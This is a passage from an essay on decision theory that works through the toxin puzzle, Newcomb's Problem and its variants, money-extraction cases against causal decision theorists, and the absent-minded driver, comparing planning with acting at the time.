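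If Kavka is right, a rational agent can't adopt a plan that she knows she will have no reason to carry out. The banker is in a similar position if no law binds her. In January she can announce that inflation will be zero, but she can't sincerely plan to keep it there if she knows she will prefer a different policy in June.

### Gauthier's case for drinking the toxin

The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) starts with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The farmer whose crop ripens first needs his neighbour's help and would gladly help her in return if that were the only way to get it. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once she has helped him he will have nothing to gain from keeping his word. He is also a poor liar, so she will help only if his promise is sincere. If at each moment he does what is best for him from then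 on, he can't make a sincere promise, and both must harvest alone.

Gauthier thinks this farmer has the wrong idea of what his aims give him reason to do. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects on how well a person's life goes, including the opportunities it opens up and the acts it recommends. Someone who honours worthwhile commitments can make sincere promises and can intend to drink the toxin. She will be ill for a day and a million dollars richer, which is better than if she had never formed the intention. Gauthier concludes that it is rational for her to drink.

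He adds that it would be rational to spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube ready to pour the toxin down your throat, if that were the only way to convince the billionaire. If a bad night and a day's illness are worth enduring, it must be better to decide to drink the toxin and then sleep in your own bed.

Gauthier defends carrying out a plan that seemed worth adopting only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed yourself. A failed threat doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless his neighbour keeps doing her part, and she stops anyway. If he carries out the threat, he loses the use of the lane, which he would have kept by maintaining it alone if he had never made the threat. Gauthier had previously defended carrying out such threats, and he acknowledged that this rule counted against his earlier view.

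The rule can also make a useful promise impossible. In another version of the harvest, the farmer gets 5 if he works alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has a 0.8 probability of getting 8 and a 0.2 probability of getting 0, and he will find out which before his turn to help. A promise to help whatever happens has an expected value of 6.4 to him. But if he is unlucky, keeping it will leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so by Gauthier's rule he would break it. His neighbour can see this. She expects 8 from helping him and 9 from refusing, so she refuses, and he gets 5. Gauthier suggests that an agent might instead judge a whole policy of making and keeping commitments, but he concedes that no account of rational deliberation can guarantee that acting on one's reasons will always best serve one's aims.

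### Whether the drinker is rational

Gauthier's opponents can agree that it would be good to be someone who drinks the toxin and still deny that drinking it is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from Parfit in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, then tells the robber to go ahead and shoot them because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. It was sensible for the man to take the drug, even though what he says under its influence is not sensible. Similarly, it could be rational to make yourself someone who drinks the toxin even if drinking it is irrational.

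Gauthier answers that this view makes rationality self-defeating, because a rational person has to get around her own reasoning to get what she wants. He admits that the view isn't contradictory, but thinks we should prefer an account of rationality without this problem. His opponents can reply that the billionaire is paying for a disposition to do something irrational. To answer them, Gauthier needs the premise that if a way of deliberating is the best one to have, every act it recommends is rational, which they deny.

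Michael Bratman, another philosopher who thinks that plans can give us reasons, asks how the planner will view her choice once the plan is over. Someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement will regret it, while someone who doesn't drink the toxin will have nothing to regret. This seems a good reason to treat the two cases differently, and according to the encyclopedia, there is no general agreement that a plausible theory should recommend drinking.

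Kavka's agent never plans to drink, and Gauthier's plans to drink and does, so neither has inconsistent strategies. An agent does have inconsistent strategies if at midnight she sincerely intends to drink the next afternoon, but when the afternoon comes she decides not to. Her utility function has stayed the same and she has learned nothing she didn't expect, yet she gets the best outcome, a million dollars and no illness. She can't get this outcome by planning to change her mind, because at midnight she has to be wrong about what she will do the next day.

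## Newcomb's Problem with a chance to commit beforehand

Kavka's billionaire pays for an intention, which you can drop once you have the money. In Newcomb's Problem, a predictor pays people for an act they haven't performed yet, and a last-minute change of mind is unlikely to fool it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

An agent has two boxes in front of her. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor has already put the million in box B if it foresaw that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it foresaw that she would take both. Nothing she does now can change what the boxes contain. The predictor has played this game with many other people and has almost never been wrong.

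*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives an argument for each choice. The argument for taking only box B is that the agent will most likely find the million in it, whereas if she takes both boxes, the predictor has most likely foreseen this and she will get only $1,000. The argument for taking both is that the predictor has already made its prediction and either put the million in box B or left it out.

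Suppose that every dollar adds the same utility, and let q be her probability that box B is full. A causal decision theorist uses the same q for both acts, because her choice has no effect on the contents:

only box B: q × 1,000,000

both boxes: q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking only box B, whatever q is. An evidential decision theorist uses the probability that box B is full given each act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking only box B is worth $990,000 to her and taking both is worth $11,000.

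With these sums, the predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for the evidential theorist to leave box A behind. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) argues that problems with this structure are fairly common, since employers try to predict whether their employees are trustworthy, and spouses whether their partners will be faithful. It also cites a 2009 survey with 931 responses in which 31.4% of philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one.

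### Committing before the prediction

Suppose the agent hears about the game the day before the predictor examines her, and she can make a resolution she cannot break. (Yudkowsky imagines that people have evolved this ability to help them stick to their diets.) The predictor can foresee a resolved person's choice as easily as anyone else's.

All sides agree that she should now resolve to take only box B. A causal theorist calculates that the resolution will cause the predictor to fill the box, so she will get $1,000,000. If she doesn't commit, she will take both boxes, the predictor will foresee it, and she will get $1,000. If the predictor is never wrong, she would pay up to $999,000 to commit herself.

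Everitt and colleagues describe a contract that would commit the agent to taking only box B. It costs $300,000 and obliges her to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Once she has signed, taking both would leave her $1,000 worse off than taking only box B, so she takes only box B. A causal theorist signs before the prediction and ends up with $700,000. After the prediction, she would refuse to sign even if the contract were free. An evidential theorist does not need the contract, since she will take only box B anyway, and she keeps the full $1,000,000.

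The causal theorist's utility function is the same on both days, and she learns nothing unexpected in between, because she knew that the predictor would examine her and leave. Yet on the first day she thinks it best to be someone who takes one box, and when she faces the boxes she thinks it best to take both. The proof that planning and acting agree doesn't apply here because she violates its sixth condition, which requires the agent to have the same account of what an act brings about at both times. She counts the contents of box B among the effects of her decision before the prediction, but not afterwards.

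### Newcomb's Soda

Evidential theorists have a similar difficulty with a different kind of case. Yudkowsky describes a gene that makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum gives some protection, with or without the gene. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew and 99% of those who don't will die of an abscess. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. A causal theorist chews gum, but an evidential theorist, at least on the simplest reading of her theory, avoids it because chewing would be evidence that she has the gene.

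Nozick, who favoured taking both boxes, asked people who would take only one how Newcomb's Problem differed from cases like this. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper thought the structure was the same. But Yudkowsky points out that a causal theorist has reason to commit herself to taking one box and never has reason to commit herself to avoiding gum.

In his own example, Newcomb's Soda, the evidential theorist can commit herself too. Experimenters will give her one of two sodas at random. The Chocolate Soda produces a desire for chocolate ice cream and the Vanilla Soda a desire for vanilla, but she can't feel either desire. She will then choose between the two ice creams. The experimenters pay $1,000,000 to everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda, and $1,000 to everyone who eats vanilla ice cream. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the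 Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

| The evidential theorist's valuation | Choosing after the soda | Committing before the soda |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate ice cream | 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 |
| Vanilla ice cream | 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000 | 0.5 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 501,000 |

Before drinking, she would rather commit herself to vanilla, and she would pay up to $1,000 to do it, because a commitment made then is no evidence about which soda she will get. Once she has drunk the soda, she wants chocolate, and she would pay up to $799,000 to be released from her commitment, provided she thought that the statistics applied to people who buy their release. Her release would change which ice cream she eats and lose her the $1,000 that comes with vanilla.

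Some evidential theorists answer such cases with the "tickle defence", arguing that an agent who notices her own urge already has the evidence her choice would give her. The desire in the example therefore has to be hidden. Yudkowsky notes that supporters of the defence also believe it leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem.

| | Committing beforehand | Choosing at the time |
|---|---|---|
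| Causal theorist with the boxes | Only box B | Both boxes |
| Evidential theorist with the boxes | Only box B | Only box B |
| Causal theorist with the ice cream | Vanilla | Vanilla |
| Evidential theorist with the ice cream | Vanilla | Chocolate |

The two theorists agree about every commitment, but each departs from what they would commit to in one of the problems. Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who had never heard of Newcomb's. Three took only box B and one took both boxes. All four chose vanilla, although one said chocolate at first. The three who took only box B therefore chose at the time what they would have wanted to commit to. The sample is tiny, as Yudkowsky says, but Nozick's suggestion that people weigh causal and evidential considerations against each other doesn't explain their choices. The same million and the same thousand are at stake in both problems, so anyone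 who gave the evidence enough weight to leave box A behind should also have chosen chocolate.

### Whether any preference has reversed

A causal theorist can deny that she changes her mind. On both days she prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and $1,000 to nothing. She pays to bind herself because she wants to influence the predictor, just as Column in McClennen's game wants to influence Row's move. The predictor will fill the opaque box if she commits to taking only that box before the prediction, whereas deciding to do so afterwards only means giving up $1,000.

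Yudkowsky replies that Column and the causal theorist are in different positions. Column has to make his commitment visible because Row can't otherwise tell what he will do, whereas the predictor can tell without a visible commitment. People who take only box B leave with a million dollars, whether they bound themselves beforehand or decided at the last minute. Yudkowsky calls the problem time-invariant because an act has the same outcome no matter when the agent decided on it. A causal theorist's need to commit herself therefore reveals inconsistency by the test Yudkowsky applied to Column.

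Yudkowsky admits that this argument "only thinly conceals" the original disagreement. A causal theorist will say that someone who commits early causes herself to get the million, while someone who decides late receives it without causing it. An evidential theorist can likewise say that choosing vanilla before the soda and choosing it afterwards are different decisions, because they provide different evidence. Yudkowsky thinks we should accept both excuses or neither, and he accepts neither, because we want good outcomes from our acts.

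But it isn't clear what "the same outcome" means. If we compare different people's payoffs, Newcomb's Soda is not time-invariant, because people who commit to vanilla beforehand get $501,000 on average, while those who choose it afterwards get about $101,000. Yudkowsky still counts the problem as time-invariant, because the experimenters pay a person the same for eating vanilla whenever she decides on it. So he must be holding her soda fixed while imagining that she decides at a different time. But with the boxes, he lets the prediction vary to match a late decision. There is good reason to treat them differently, since the predictor works out what she will decide and the experimenters don't. A causal theorist, however, thinks the prediction is as fixed as the soda by the time she faces the boxes. The test begs the question against her, because it relies on the prediction varying with the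 decision.

Two agents can assign the same utility to every sum of money and the same probability to every combination of act and prediction, and still disagree about whether to leave box A behind. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) represents causal decision theory, evidential decision theory and a later rival, functional decision theory, as different operations on the same graph of Newcomb's Problem. Constant utilities and coherent beliefs therefore don't determine a strategy until we say what counts as the result of an act. Yudkowsky's original comparison leaves out this definition. A causal theorist uses one definition throughout, but by that definition the million is a result of her decision on the first day and not of her decision on the second.

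Spohn, in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that a causal decision theorist facing the boxes should take only one, and should drink Kavka's toxin, without giving up her theory. His models include how the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her acts.

### Rachel and Irene

The philosopher James Joyce gave a well-known defence of taking both boxes in a 1999 book, and *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* quotes it at length. In his version, a psychologist has paid $1,000,000 into the account of anyone she expects to refuse a further $1,000. Irene refuses the $1,000 and is rich, unlike Rachel, who takes it.

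Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel answers that the psychologist knew she was the type to take the money, so $1,000 was the most she could get. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel says she does, but that this is no reason to refuse the money now. She wishes she had been given Irene's options, which is different from approving of Irene's choice.

Yudkowsky finds this unacceptable. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, he argues that a rational person should never envy someone else's mere choice, though they might envy another person's genes if the psychologist paid people for their genes. Irene's only advantage over Rachel is her choice, and the psychologist doesn't care how she arrived at it. Yudkowsky's advice is to "just do the act you envy."

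Rachel's position is consistent, and it explains why she would have committed herself beforehand if she had had the chance. Before the psychologist made her prediction, Rachel could have become the type who refuses the $1,000 in order to get the million. Once the $1,000 is in front of her, becoming that type can no longer get her the million, and she would expect to leave with nothing if she followed Yudkowsky's advice. *On Functional Decision Theory* takes the same view, accepting that most people who rationally take both boxes get $1,000 while almost all of those who irrationally take one become millionaires. Yudkowsky is right, though, that Irene has better options only because of what she was going to choose. Rachel treats those options as something Irene happened to be given, and whether Rachel may do so depends again on whether the prediction varies with the choice.

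### A button and a bet

So far the causal theorist has been able to point out that the prediction comes between the commitment and the choice. Her defence should be weaker if the prediction comes before both decisions, as it does in Ahmed's case of the boxes and the bet. Ahmed used this case against the main argument for taking both boxes, which relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* reports Ahmed's view that whatever supports this principle for single acts also supports it for sequences of acts. A causal theorist violates the version for sequences when she takes one box and then bets that the prediction was right. Schwarz replies, as before, that she controls only the decision in front of her.

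By her own figures, the agent lost nothing from the conflict in that case. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* examines another case, Ahmed's Psycho Insurance, in which she seems certain to lose money. She can press a button that loses her $1 if a very reliable predictor predicted she would press it, and wins her $1 if it predicted she wouldn't. Before she learns the result, she can also bet that the prediction was right, winning 50 cents if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't.

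| Plan | Predictor foresaw pressing | Predictor foresaw not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, no bet | −$1 | $1 |
| Don't press, but bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |
| Neither | $0 | $0 |

Whether or not she presses the button, she will then be confident that the predictor foresaw her choice, so she will take the bet. Knowing this, she compares the first row with the third. If q is her probability that the predictor foresaw pressing, not pressing is worth 0.5 − 2q, which is less than the −0.5 from pressing whenever q is above one half. According to Ahmed, a causal theorist with such a q must press the button, take the bet and lose 50 cents for certain, when she could have done neither and lost nothing.

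Schwarz objects that q should change as she deliberates. If she becomes convinced that she won't press the button, she will also be convinced that the predictor foresaw this, and not pressing will then look best. He requires a decision to be stable, meaning that it still looks best once she knows she has made it. Not pressing is stable and has an expected gain of 50 cents. Pressing also seems to be stable, but has an expected loss of 50 cents. On the version of causal decision theory that he prefers, she should choose the best stable decision, so she doesn't press the button and wins her bet.

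A more permissive version, on which any stable decision is acceptable, seems to allow the certain loss, but Schwarz doubts that even this version does. Suppose the agent is about to press the button, is sure that the predictor foresaw this, and considers not pressing. If she would still believe that the predictor foresaw pressing after she left the button alone, she would turn down the bet and lose nothing, so pressing wasn't stable.

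His preferred rule avoids the loss, but I'm not sure how well it fits the reasons for being a causal theorist. Not pressing is the better of the two stable decisions because the predictor will have foreseen it, and she can't influence the prediction.

### Buying a box from someone who predicted the purchase

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a simpler way to lose money. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75. Whichever box he buys contains the money with probability 0.25, so it is worth 75 cents on average. An evidential theorist buys neither box, because buying one loses 25 cents on average.

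A causal theorist buys a box. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities, before he decides, that the seller predicted he would buy the first box or the second, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the boxes is full with probability one half or more. By his calculation that box is worth at least $1.50, so he expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it. As soon as he has paid, he conditions on his purchase and realizes that the box is probably empty.

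Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice to turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that for 20 cents she will not make the offer. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy a box, and on Monday he treats that purchase like any other foreseeable event, so he expects to lose 25 cents on it. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

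So on Monday he pays to prevent a purchase that he would consider a bargain on Tuesday. He wants only money on both days, he learns nothing in between, and the prediction is made before Monday, so he can't say that he has since lost any influence over the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this makes his inconsistency much worse than the one in Newcomb's Problem. To the objection that a bookmaker in a proper Dutch book mustn't know more than the bettor, they reply that someone else could make the prediction and fill the boxes, and the seller needn't look inside.

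Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss several replies, one of which is that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. But the seller needs to be only slightly better than chance. If she guesses correctly 60% of the time which box he will buy, she can put $2.25 in the other one. He will think that one of the boxes is worth at least $1.12, but the box he buys will contain 90 cents on average. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against human opponents.

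The buyer could toss a coin, which would gain him 50 cents on average if the seller couldn't foresee how it would land. But as a causal decision theorist, he never strictly prefers tossing a coin to buying the box he thinks is more likely to be full. He will consider tossing one only if the boxes seem equally good, and the seller can prevent that by adding a cent to one of them. If she can see him toss the coin, she can also respond by emptying the boxes.

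Another reply is to change the theory so that on Tuesday the buyer follows the plan he would have committed himself to on Monday. He then keeps his 20 cents, because planning to buy nothing is better than paying for the same result. He still loses 25 cents on average, though, because the prediction was already fixed on Monday and the best plan still seems to be to buy a box. The change also has the odd consequence that an unrelated earlier decision can affect what an agent does in Newcomb's Problem. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces the boxes on Saturday. If she follows the plan she would have committed herself to before her first decision, she takes one box. Without the peppermint, her first decision would have come after the scan and she would have taken both. Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that causal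 theorists will find this unacceptable.

Rothfus (2022), in *A plan-based causal decision theory*, also proposes evaluating plans, in response to a different sequential case by the philosopher Jack Spencer. He attributes the trouble in that case to causal theorists valuing their present and future acts differently. The same difference explains the 20 cents. On Monday the buyer treats his future purchase as evidence about the boxes, but on Tuesday he doesn't treat the purchase he is considering as evidence.

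The buyer might instead use a set of probability distributions and judge each option by the distribution that is worst for it. Each box is probably empty under at least one distribution, so he buys neither, and he can still take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem. But as the example of the urn with the lettered balls showed, rules of this kind can themselves produce conflicts between planning and acting.

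In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that a causal theorist should buy a box. Each box looks like a bargain only while the buyer thinks he won't choose it, so the decision to buy it is unstable. Buying nothing is also unstable, because he would then expect to find $3 in each box. Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will be resolved, he makes a profit on average and does better than an evidential theorist. If she can foresee it, nothing he could settle on is stable. Schwarz suggests that buying nothing may still be better than buying a box, or that no option is either permitted or forbidden. It would then be sensible to pay the 20 cents only if the buyer knew he was inclined to do something foolish on Tuesday.

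This means that causal decision theory, at least in the version that Schwarz defends, doesn't recommend the loss. But it may leave the buyer without advice, even though he can obviously avoid losing money by walking away.

### Paying to swap boxes

Schwarz finds a case by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow more puzzling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, or C for A). A reliable predictor has foreseen both choices. It put nothing in the box she would end up with, $100 in the next one, and a $100 debt in the remaining one.

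Suppose she has taken A. If the predictor predicted that she would keep it, A is empty and B holds $100. If it predicted that she would swap, A holds the debt and B is empty. Either way B is worth $100 more than A, so a causal theorist pays $60 to swap. She almost certainly gets an empty box and loses her $60. An evidential theorist keeps her first box and loses nothing.

Gallow thinks this doesn't show that either choice is irrational. He treats a person at different times as different agents, who can harm one another as people sometimes do by overgrazing a common pasture. Schwarz agrees that we can't judge the individual choices by the result, but he rejects the comparison. People who all care only about the same total good can't ruin a common pasture like this, and the agent wants the same dollars at both stages. Schwarz argues instead that causal theorists do worse because the game is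 unfavourable to them. The predictor puts a debt in the box of anyone who is going to swap, so by the time a causal theorist decides whether to pay, she already has a worse box than an evidential theorist would. She is in Rachel's position again, and the question is still whether she may treat the prediction as something that merely happened to her.

### Planning single acts and planning whole policies

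An evidential theorist also has trouble with sequences of choices. Everitt and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's Problem in which the agent may look into box B before she chooses. Once she has looked, her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents, so she will take both boxes whatever she sees. A predictor that foresees this will leave box B empty, so she avoids looking even though looking is free. If both boxes were transparent, she would pay to commit beforehand to taking only box B. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that she can excuse this in the same way that a causal theorist excuses wanting to commit. Her commitment is evidence about what is in box B only until she sees the contents.

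Everitt and colleagues asked more generally how the two theories apply to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes. The agent has a model of the world in which a hidden state, such as a prediction or an infection, may affect both its actions and its observations. It cares about the sum of its utilities up to a fixed final date, so discounting cannot cause a conflict. They also require its policy to prescribe, at every point, the act the agent then values most, so it never plans to do something it will later reject.

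"Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory" describes two ways to extend evidential decision theory to a series of decisions. The agent can treat only its next act as evidence about the hidden state, or it can treat its whole remaining policy as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. Causal decision theory has only one extension, because an agent that considers the effects of fixing its whole policy makes the same prediction about its next observation as one that fixes only its next act. Neither agent treats its own future acts as evidence.

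The two evidential agents differ in a problem about a parasite that makes people fond of cats and has unpleasant side effects. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it, and may later meet a kitten that would be pleasant to stroke. Both evidential agents would leave the kitten alone, since stroking it would be evidence of infection. The agent that considers only its next act can't use this as evidence about its health until it meets a kitten, so it sees the doctor. The other agent reasons from the start that it would not stroke a kitten and is therefore probably healthy, so it doesn't pay for the doctor. The causal agent sees the doctor and strokes the kitten.

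An agent can treat a whole policy as evidence without committing itself to that policy. Such an agent still takes both boxes if it has looked inside, because it may choose only policies that it would still want to follow at each step. In the version of causal decision theory that evaluates plans, by contrast, the buyer keeps to Monday's plan on Tuesday without recalculating. This is why Everitt and colleagues can prove that planning acts and planning policies are equivalent for a causal agent, while Oesterheld and Conitzer find a difference.

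Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by whether the agent "wins", meaning that it gets the most utility. They think a winning agent would take one box and also stroke the kitten, so neither theory satisfies them. But people who leave kittens alone are healthier on average, just as people who leave box A behind are richer on average. To say that those who leave kittens alone lose while those who leave box A win, we must already believe that the prediction depends on the choice and the parasite doesn't.

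## The driver who cannot remember which exit this is

In Newcomb's Problem, an agent's choice is linked to someone else's prediction of it. The online entry *absentminded driver* points out that a bad memory can also link two choices by the same person, without any predictor.

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The second highway exit leads home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he can spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he comes to one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this about himself, and he has no way to keep count.

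Suppose first that he can't choose at random. He must do the same thing at both exits, because he can't tell them apart. Exiting gets him 0 and driving on gets him 1, so he plans to drive on.

When he comes to an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, because he plans to drive on at both. Leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, while driving on is worth 1, so he wants to leave. His utility function hasn't changed since he was in the bar, and he has learned nothing he didn't expect, because he was certain to reach an exit. If he acts on this calculation, he leaves at the first exit and gets 0.

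The new plan doesn't last either. If he always leaves at the exit he reaches, he can't have passed one already, so this must be the first and he should drive on.

Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict here between two principles. One is that a person who has chosen the best plan needn't reconsider it unless he learns something or his tastes change. The other is that he should always do what has the highest expected utility given his current beliefs.

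Game theorists say that an agent has imperfect recall if it loses information it once had. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the term "absentmindedness" for the special case in which an agent can't distinguish two choice points on the same route. Following an idea that Isbell published in 1957, they note that the agent could be an organization rather than a person, with members who share the same aims but have to follow one simple instruction wherever they are.

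### Leaving the choice to chance

The driver can do better by tossing a coin at each exit. Let p be the probability that he drives on when he comes to one. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so in the bar the strategy is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

A fair coin gives him 1.25. The best value of p is 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

An expected utility maximizer usually doesn't need to randomize. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, again following Isbell, that randomizing can beat every fixed plan only if the agent is absent-minded. The proof that planning and acting agree assumes that the agent forgets nothing, and it gives each act its own term. The driver applies one rule twice on the same trip, which is why his formula contains p².

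What should he believe when he reaches an exit? If he follows his plan, then on average for every three trips he comes to the first exit three times and the second exit twice. So he gives a probability of 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he could now choose a new probability r of driving on, for this exit and any later one. It would be worth

3/5 × (4r − 3r²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3r)

This is highest at r = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. Keeping to 2/3 gives an expected payoff of only 1.6, so he wants to change his plan again, even though always using 1/3 has an expected payoff of only 1 when calculated at the bar.

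| Probability of driving on | Value in the bar | Probability that an exit is the first | Probability he would now switch to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 4/9 | 1.19 | 9/13 | 4/9 |

By this calculation, driving on with probability 4/9 is the only strategy he would never want to revise. Its expected payoff is about 0.15 lower than that of the best plan.

### Which acts the driver controls

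Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, call the example "provocative and worth having" but deny that it contains any paradox or inconsistency. In their view, the driver controls only his action at the exit where he is. He knows that he will reason the same way at the other exit, but he must take his action there as given.

If he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, leaving at this one is worth

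3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

If he drives on and this is the first exit, he will leave at the next with probability 1/3 and otherwise reach the motel, which averages 2. If it is the second, he gets 1. So driving on is worth

3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Since he is indifferent between the two acts, he has no reason to depart from his plan, and his strategies aren't inconsistent.

The two figures match for a general reason. If his rule is to drive on with probability p, driving on at this exit beats leaving by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the rate at which the plan's expected payoff, 4p − 3p², rises with p. That rate is zero at the best plan, so driving on and leaving are equally good. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved a general version of this in their original paper, with help from discussions with Aumann. If a strategy is best in advance, every act it might prescribe is also best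 at the time, as long as the agent takes its acts elsewhere as given and bases its probabilities on how often it would be in each position.

The result assumes that if one position looks like another to the agent, the second also looks like the first. This could fail for a driver who always recognizes the first exit but, at the second, is unsure which one he has reached. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops the assumption and constructs a case in which the plan that is best in advance isn't best when it is time to act.

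The two sides therefore differ about what the driver is choosing. In the calculation that leads to 1/3, he chooses a rule and expects to follow it at the next exit too. Aumann and colleagues have him choose only what to do at the current exit. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein's (1997) reply to critics, finds both assumptions possible and neither compelling. Aumann and colleagues had said that a driver would need a mysterious psychic process to control his act at the other exit. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what mysterious process would convince him that changing his mind now is a one-time event and no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances a few miles on.

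This is a fair question, but it also counts against the calculation that leads to 1/3. If the driver can infer from his present reasoning what he will do at the next exit, because he will reason the same way there, he should also be able to infer what he did at the previous one. Yet the calculation uses the new rule for the next exit and the old rule for the probability that he has already passed the first. That would make sense if he could carry a new rule forward, but then he would be remembering something from the first exit.

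Other replies reach the same strategy as Aumann and colleagues through different arguments. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that decision problems should never include two indistinguishable choice points on one route, and recasts the driver as two agents, each equally likely to come first. If both agents follow the same rule, they drive on with probability 2/3. But as Piccione and Rubinstein point out, one agent could always leave while the other always drives on. This would yield 2 on average, which no strategy gives the real driver, because he can't tell which agent he is.

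The case without a coin is harder for Aumann's side. If the driver expects to drive on at the other exit, leaving has an expected payoff of 2, compared with 1 for driving on, but if he expects to leave there, driving on gives him 4 and leaving gives him 0. He therefore has no stable choice when he takes his other act as given, although in the bar he can easily see that driving on is the better plan. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest here, and they see no reason why a rational agent must be able to randomize.

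They also offer a variant meant to revive the conflict when the driver can randomize. A program in the car drives on with probability 2/3. At each exit it prompts him to type Y to accept this, or N to replace it with a program that runs for the rest of the trip without prompting him again. Intuitively, a driver with a rational program should always type Y. But if the replacement drives on with probability 1/3, a driver who believes he would have typed Y before expects 1.8 from typing N and 1.6 from typing Y.

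However, the keyboard gives him a new option, because a trip on which he has typed N continues without further questions. He could take this into account even when planning in the bar. If he plans to type N a quarter of the time, his expected utility is 1.375, compared with 1.333 for always typing Y. So always typing Y is no longer the best plan, as the calculation at the exit correctly indicates.

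### Forgetting without going round in circles

Ordinary forgetfulness can also make an agent's later calculation differ from her plan. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a case in which an agent learns something, acts on it and then forgets it before a second choice. To use simpler numbers than theirs, suppose a woman draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. She can stop at once and receive $2 if it is red or nothing if it is black. Otherwise, she must name the colour later, after she has forgotten it, and she wins $3 if she is right.

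Her best plan is to stop if the card is red, and to carry on and say "black" if it is black. This gives her $2.50 on average. But when she sees a red card, she would rather carry on and say "red", for $3. If she is going to forget this new plan along with the card, she will follow the old one, say "black" and win nothing, so she should stop.

The economist Pierpaolo Battigalli argued on these grounds that an agent can't plan to change what it does at a point where it won't be able to tell that the plan has changed. Piccione and Rubinstein reply with an example from a battlefield. An observer may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the officer in charge of the artillery, but can still tell him whether to fire. Similarly, a person might forget a detailed report but remember the conclusion they drew from it. But then the woman could have planned from the start to remember "red" or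 "black", which would have won her $3 every time. The conflict arises because she is allowed to carry a conclusion forward after the draw, but isn't allowed to plan on doing so.

### How likely it is to be the first exit

Self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about where, when or who one is, don't always change the way other beliefs do. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry imagine a passenger in a car that leaves the highway at each exit with probability 1/2. He has no control over the car, and his memory is as bad as the driver's. Before the trip, his probability that the car will pass both exits is 1/4. At an exit it is 1/3, even though he was already certain that he would reach an exit.

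For $30, the driver can buy a ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both exits. Before the trip, he expects to lose $5 on it, so he refuses. At an exit, he expects to gain $3.33, so he buys. He hasn't changed his plan by doing so. If he stays on at the first exit, he buys a second ticket at the next one, and this strategy of buying at every exit has an expected value of $5 before the trip. He would therefore have planned to buy at the exits, even though he wouldn't buy a ticket before the trip, when he can't yet be at the second exit.

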